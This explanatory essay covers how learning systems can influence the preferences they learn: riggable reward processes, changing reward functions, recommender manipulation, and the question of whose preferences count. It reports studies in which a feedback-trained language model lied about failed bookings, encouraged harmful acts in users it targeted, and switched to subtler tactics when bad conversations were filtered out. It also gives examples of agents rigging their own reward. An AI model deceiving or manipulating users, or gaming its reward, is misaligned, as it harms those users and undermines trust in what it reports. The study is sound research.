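A person who stays after a win and switches after a loss learns poorly on her own, because she never settles on the best arm. But the robot can tell from each request whether its last pull won. With the robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. So the person who learns best alone is not always the easiest to help. A nearly optimal learner takes her whole history into account, so any one request may reveal less about the last result.

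In another version, the robot could pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It first tried different arms so she could learn about them, then watched what she chose, and then pulled the one she seemed to prefer. A robot that assumed she already knew the payouts skipped the first stage.

The robot doesn't always need an exact model of how the person learns. A robot trained to help the first kind of person in the table also helped the next three. The reverse often failed, since only a robot with the right model helped the first kind of person at all. Chan and colleagues didn't test real people, whose ways of learning probably vary more than these simple rules.

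### Rewards that change over time

When the preferences themselves change, the learner needs a reward function that varies with time. One way to write it is as a mixture of fixed parts with changing weights:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, g_k(s).$$

For an animal in a maze, one map $g_k$ might mark a water source and another the animal's nest. Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow used this kind of model in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022) to study mice exploring a labyrinth.

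The learner has to limit how fast the reward weights can change, because otherwise it could fit every step perfectly with a new reward. This limit works like a forgetting factor, since a loose one lets the estimates follow noise and a tight one makes them lag behind real changes. Even a well-chosen limit cannot separate changes in preferences from changes in knowledge. A mouse that goes to the water more directly on its second day may be thirstier or may have learned the way.

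A changing weight does not always mean a changing preference. A mouse may always prefer drinking when it is thirsty and exploring when it isn't. One fixed reward function describes this behaviour if the state includes thirst, but if the state omits it, the mouse's preferences seem to change. A learner that can measure such a condition should therefore add it to the state before inferring that the reward function has changed.

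Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, studied an agent that adjusts its own priorities. In one of their environments it waits in a queue for food and balances energy against morality, which it loses by cutting in. In another it crosses a maze while dealing with deadlines, hazards and limited energy. The agent goes through the following steps:

1. It looks at the last few states and forms a probability distribution over the weights it might give its objectives.
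2. It samples several sets of weights from this distribution.
3. It chooses the set with the highest predicted value and acts on it.

During training, the agent learns to make weights $w$ more probable when they give its estimated returns $G$ a high value. The probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot G)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the returns affect it. The researchers added terms that discourage extreme or erratic weights.

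The agent reached the goal in 59% of maze episodes, compared with 1.1% for the best of the main alternatives, which kept its weights fixed. In the queue it obtained food in 40% of episodes, compared with 25% for the best alternative. It also did better than an agent with direct information about the changes. The researchers had intended that agent as a practical upper limit, but its rule for setting its weights can't have been the best.

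These results show that changing priorities can help an agent complete a task, but not that the method can recover anyone's preferences, because no person was observed and the measure of success stayed the same throughout. The rule for learning the weights also favours whichever objective is going well. Suppose the estimated returns are 1 for speed and −3 for safety. Equal weights give a value of −1, while putting all the weight on speed gives 1, so the rule shifts weight away from safety just when safety is going badly.

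One of the terms Cao and colleagues add is meant to discourage the agent from giving weight to objectives that are currently out of reach. That may be sensible for an agent solving a maze. But a learner that applied the same rule to a man whose health was failing would infer that he cared less about his health. To find out whether he did, it would need to observe what he chose when a treatment might help.

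## When the learner influences the preferences it learns

A learner can mistake a sick man's resignation for a change in his priorities without influencing those priorities. The risk that it will influence them grows if it also chooses what he reads and hears, and if its score depends on his satisfaction. It can then raise its score by improving his health, which is hard, or by getting him to care less about his health, which may be easier.

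A learner that finished learning before it acted would never face this choice. An online learner's actions can affect the evidence about its goal and, if the person changes, the goal itself. (In cooperative IRL the person's preferences stay fixed, so only the evidence can change.)

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. She asks one parent, adopts the answer as her reward function, and pursues it. The banker reward function, $R_B$, is easy to satisfy and gives her a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives her 1.

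Suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She does best by asking her mother, although she learns nothing new from the answer. If asking her mother lowers her reward by 1 under either reward function, she still asks her, because she gets 9 that way and only 1 by asking her father. Yet asking her father would have been better by either reward function alone, worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

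Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. On average, a policy $\pi$ leads to the reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, this average is the same for every policy. Here the average is $R_B$ if the child asks her mother and $R_D$ if she asks her father, so the process is riggable.

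A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. Let an environment $e$ include everything the agent doesn't choose, such as what each parent would say. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_e P(R \mid e)\, P(e \mid h).$$

If the child knows that her parents would name the same career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because she would learn the same thing from either parent. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because each career has a 50% chance whichever parent she asks. But it is still influenceable, because when her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", her reward function depends on whom she asks,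 so no value of $P(R \mid e)$ fits both histories.

An agent can exploit this kind of process too. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and its reward function rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

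Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions. The counterpart's own reward functions can be strange. For the child with independent parents, it assigns $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ to the environment where both would say "banker", so succeeding as a doctor there lowers her reward. Since the averages match, the best behaviour is the same, and an uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would still lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability prevents an agent from influencing which reward function it learns, but doesn't guarantee that the reward function is sensible.

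### Putting the reward out of reach

An uninfluenceable process depends on the assumption that some fact the agent's actions cannot change determines the true reward. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the agent's goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change its goal.

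Bayesian IRL makes the same assumption when it attributes all of a person's actions to a single reward function. But the protection depends on an accurate model of the person. In an earlier example, how much the train passenger seemed to value her time depended on how the assistant phrased its question. If the assistant scores better when she seems to value her time highly, it can raise its score by using only the phrasing that produces that answer.

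Armstrong and colleagues tested the envelope idea on a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is set by what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They assumed the mother's answer was correct.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
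|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal probability | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents because it gives the money half weight until it asks. In the third, it asks the father, who is nearer, and acts on the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree.

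The counterfactual agent does better partly because the researchers gave it the right target. Someone has to choose that target in advance and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a program. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to balance protecting the process from manipulation with keeping the freedom to correct their own mistakes later.

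### Rewards that a system can change

If a person's preferences change, there may be no single fact about what she wants for the reward to depend on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set of cognitive states $\theta$, which include the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and the system's actions can change both the outside world and the person:

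$$\tau(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob rates a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him the theories.

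Suppose the system maximises the sum of the rewards that Bob assigns at each step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$, while always showing him the theories earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Over two steps, these totals are 20 and 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, they are 30 and 100, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

The thirsty mouse in the labyrinth had a fixed reward function once thirst was part of the state. Adding $\theta$ to the state doesn't settle Bob's case, because each version of Bob has an opinion about what should happen to the other. The original Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he later comes to enjoy them. A reward function that used only his current opinion at each step would favor the later Bob, because it would ignore the original Bob's objection once his preferences changed.

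The sum also assumes that the two versions of Bob use the same scale, but utilities provide no basis for comparing scales between people, or between two versions of one person. If we divided the conspiracy theorist's numbers by 20, his preferences would be the same, but showing him the theories would yield only 5 per step and would never be worthwhile. The original Bob might also exaggerate his objection to protect himself, but the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in return.

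### How far ahead the system plans

A designer could try to remove the incentive by making the system plan over a shorter horizon. This prevents influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve, and discourages influence whose benefits arrive later, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of problems in which the reward function can change only once, irreversibly. They prove that a sufficiently long horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system if the average reward per step after the change is higher than anything it can achieve without it.

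However, a system with a short horizon can miss later harm. A misleading headline may get a click today but make the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans one step ahead chooses the headline, because it ignores the later loss of readers that a longer horizon can take into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the harm from influence lowers later rewards, as it does when people become annoyed but not when they become easier to please.

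### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which reward function should judge each step.

| Objective | Which reward function judges a step | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at that step | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing; in Bob's case, influence is worthwhile even in a single step |
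| Initial reward | The one the person starts with | It can lock in old preferences, or serve them by making the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | The system can often do little or nothing |
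| Myopic reward | The current one, with a horizon of one step | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person for the worse |
| Unambiguous improvement | All that the person could come to have | If they disagree strongly, only inaction is allowed |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how serving someone's initial preferences can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although Derek, once a poet, gives each step a reward of −10.

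The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it chooses one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring worse under another. It would allow a tutor whose lessons the student values both before and after learning the subject, but it would stop a system from showing Bob anything his original self objects to.

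Existing methods resemble several of these objectives. A recommender system that maximises long-run engagement is close to real-time reward. RLHF is close to final reward when annotators judge a response after reading it, because by then the response may have flattered or misled them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time is closest to initial reward.

### Simulated users

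*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested for these incentives in a simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and users chose content by softmax. Their tastes drifted towards those they expected the system to satisfy. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in some parts of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

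The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over ten steps. They then measured how well the content users chose matched their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content. A third recommender maximised all three measures together.

| How the users' choices are judged | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender trained on all three measures |
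|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards one region of the circle, where they chose content that their earlier selves would not have valued. Training on all three measures largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The size of that reduction is more informative than the recommender's good scores on the three measures, which were expected because it was trained to maximise them.

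Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of how users change, using only records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, scoring it 1.28 by users' initial tastes when the true score was −0.08. They had designed the environment so that it rewards manipulation, so the experiment shows that this incentive can lead to manipulation but not how often it does. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

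In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model from Meta on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement.

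Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It scored the same on standard tests for toxicity and flattery as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking.

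These therapy users already wanted encouragement, so the model was finding people whose approval was easy to win, without necessarily changing what they wanted. Another experiment comes closer to influence, with simulated users who asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time and gave better ratings afterwards if they tried it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

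Their results suggest that ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about its annotators, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them, whereas users reveal details about themselves in conversation that it can exploit. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but raises a similar concern. It argues that a system with information about someone's values and weaknesses could gradually shift that person's preferences for commercial or political gain while appearing to serve them. This is a prediction, and the paper does not measure such shifts.

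### Evidence from people

Experiments with people support parts of this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which manipulative tactics to use. But the agents were given those objectives, so the result shows that people are susceptible to manipulation without showing that a system would learn to manipulate them from their feedback.

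In a user study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, RLHF led language models to mislead human annotators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions, although nobody had told the models to do so. However, the annotators formed false beliefs about whether an answer was right, which is different from wanting something new. Someone who hears from a chatbot that the fast train is cancelled may book the slow one while still preferring the fast one.

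*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can protect people, and it also measures shifts in belief. To demonstrate induced preference change, an experiment would have to randomly assign real users to a system that learns from their reactions or to one that doesn't learn, then compare what the two groups want after they stop using the systems. The comparison group is needed because people's own choices can change what they like. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence that a learning system will shift preferences in ways that serve its objective comes from theory and simulation.

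### Whose preferences count

Better measurements would not settle which changes are acceptable. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and lying on her couch, and an app can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired but is glad of it once energised. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, and no rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

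For example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food.

One answer is to follow her present preferences and order the food. Alice is the one the decision affects now, and refusing would override an adult's choice about her own dinner. But present preferences are the easiest for a system to change before it obeys them. Her first request was also a present preference when she made it, and she made it to constrain her later choices.

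Another answer is to ask which decision Alice will approve of later, since people often judge better in hindsight. Many students, for example, are grateful for lessons they resented at the time. But the assistant might spend months soothing Alice's worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. She would then sincerely approve of what it had done, but its influence would have produced that approval.

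The assistant could instead follow the preferences Alice would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. This explains what is wrong with deceiving her, and it lets the assistant disregard a request based on a mistake, for example if she wrongly believes that she has recovered. But nobody can put Alice in this state and ask her, so the assistant would have to guess, and it could dismiss any objection she made as a sign that she was uninformed. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that there is one true reward function, since different versions of a person may disagree in ways that more information would not resolve.

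The remaining answer is to judge the assistant by the preferences Alice would have had without it. The assistant can't change this standard, so it gains nothing by making her easier to please. But a fixed standard can still reward harmful influence. Derek would have kept his ambition if no system had interfered, so a system judged by that ambition would still push him into poetry. And without the assistant, advertisements for fast food would still have influenced Alice's preferences. This standard also gives no credit for good influence, which is what people want from a teacher or a therapist.

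*Constructive Alignment* proposes a compromise that limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from the course they would otherwise have taken. Suppose a reader would choose long articles 60% of the time next year without a news feed and 35% with it. The feed shifts that share by 25 percentage points, so a designer who allowed at most 10 would reject it. The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without the feed, and it treats harmful and helpful shifts of the same size alike.

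Since each standard has a known way of failing, judging a system by several at once seems safer than trusting any one. The recommender trained on three measures is an example, though its success was in a simulation and came with lower engagement. Alice could also say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts, such as accurate information about her diet but not false reassurance. Recording this before the assistant starts would keep the assistant from changing her answer, but it would also hold her to that answer if she later had good reasons to change her mind.
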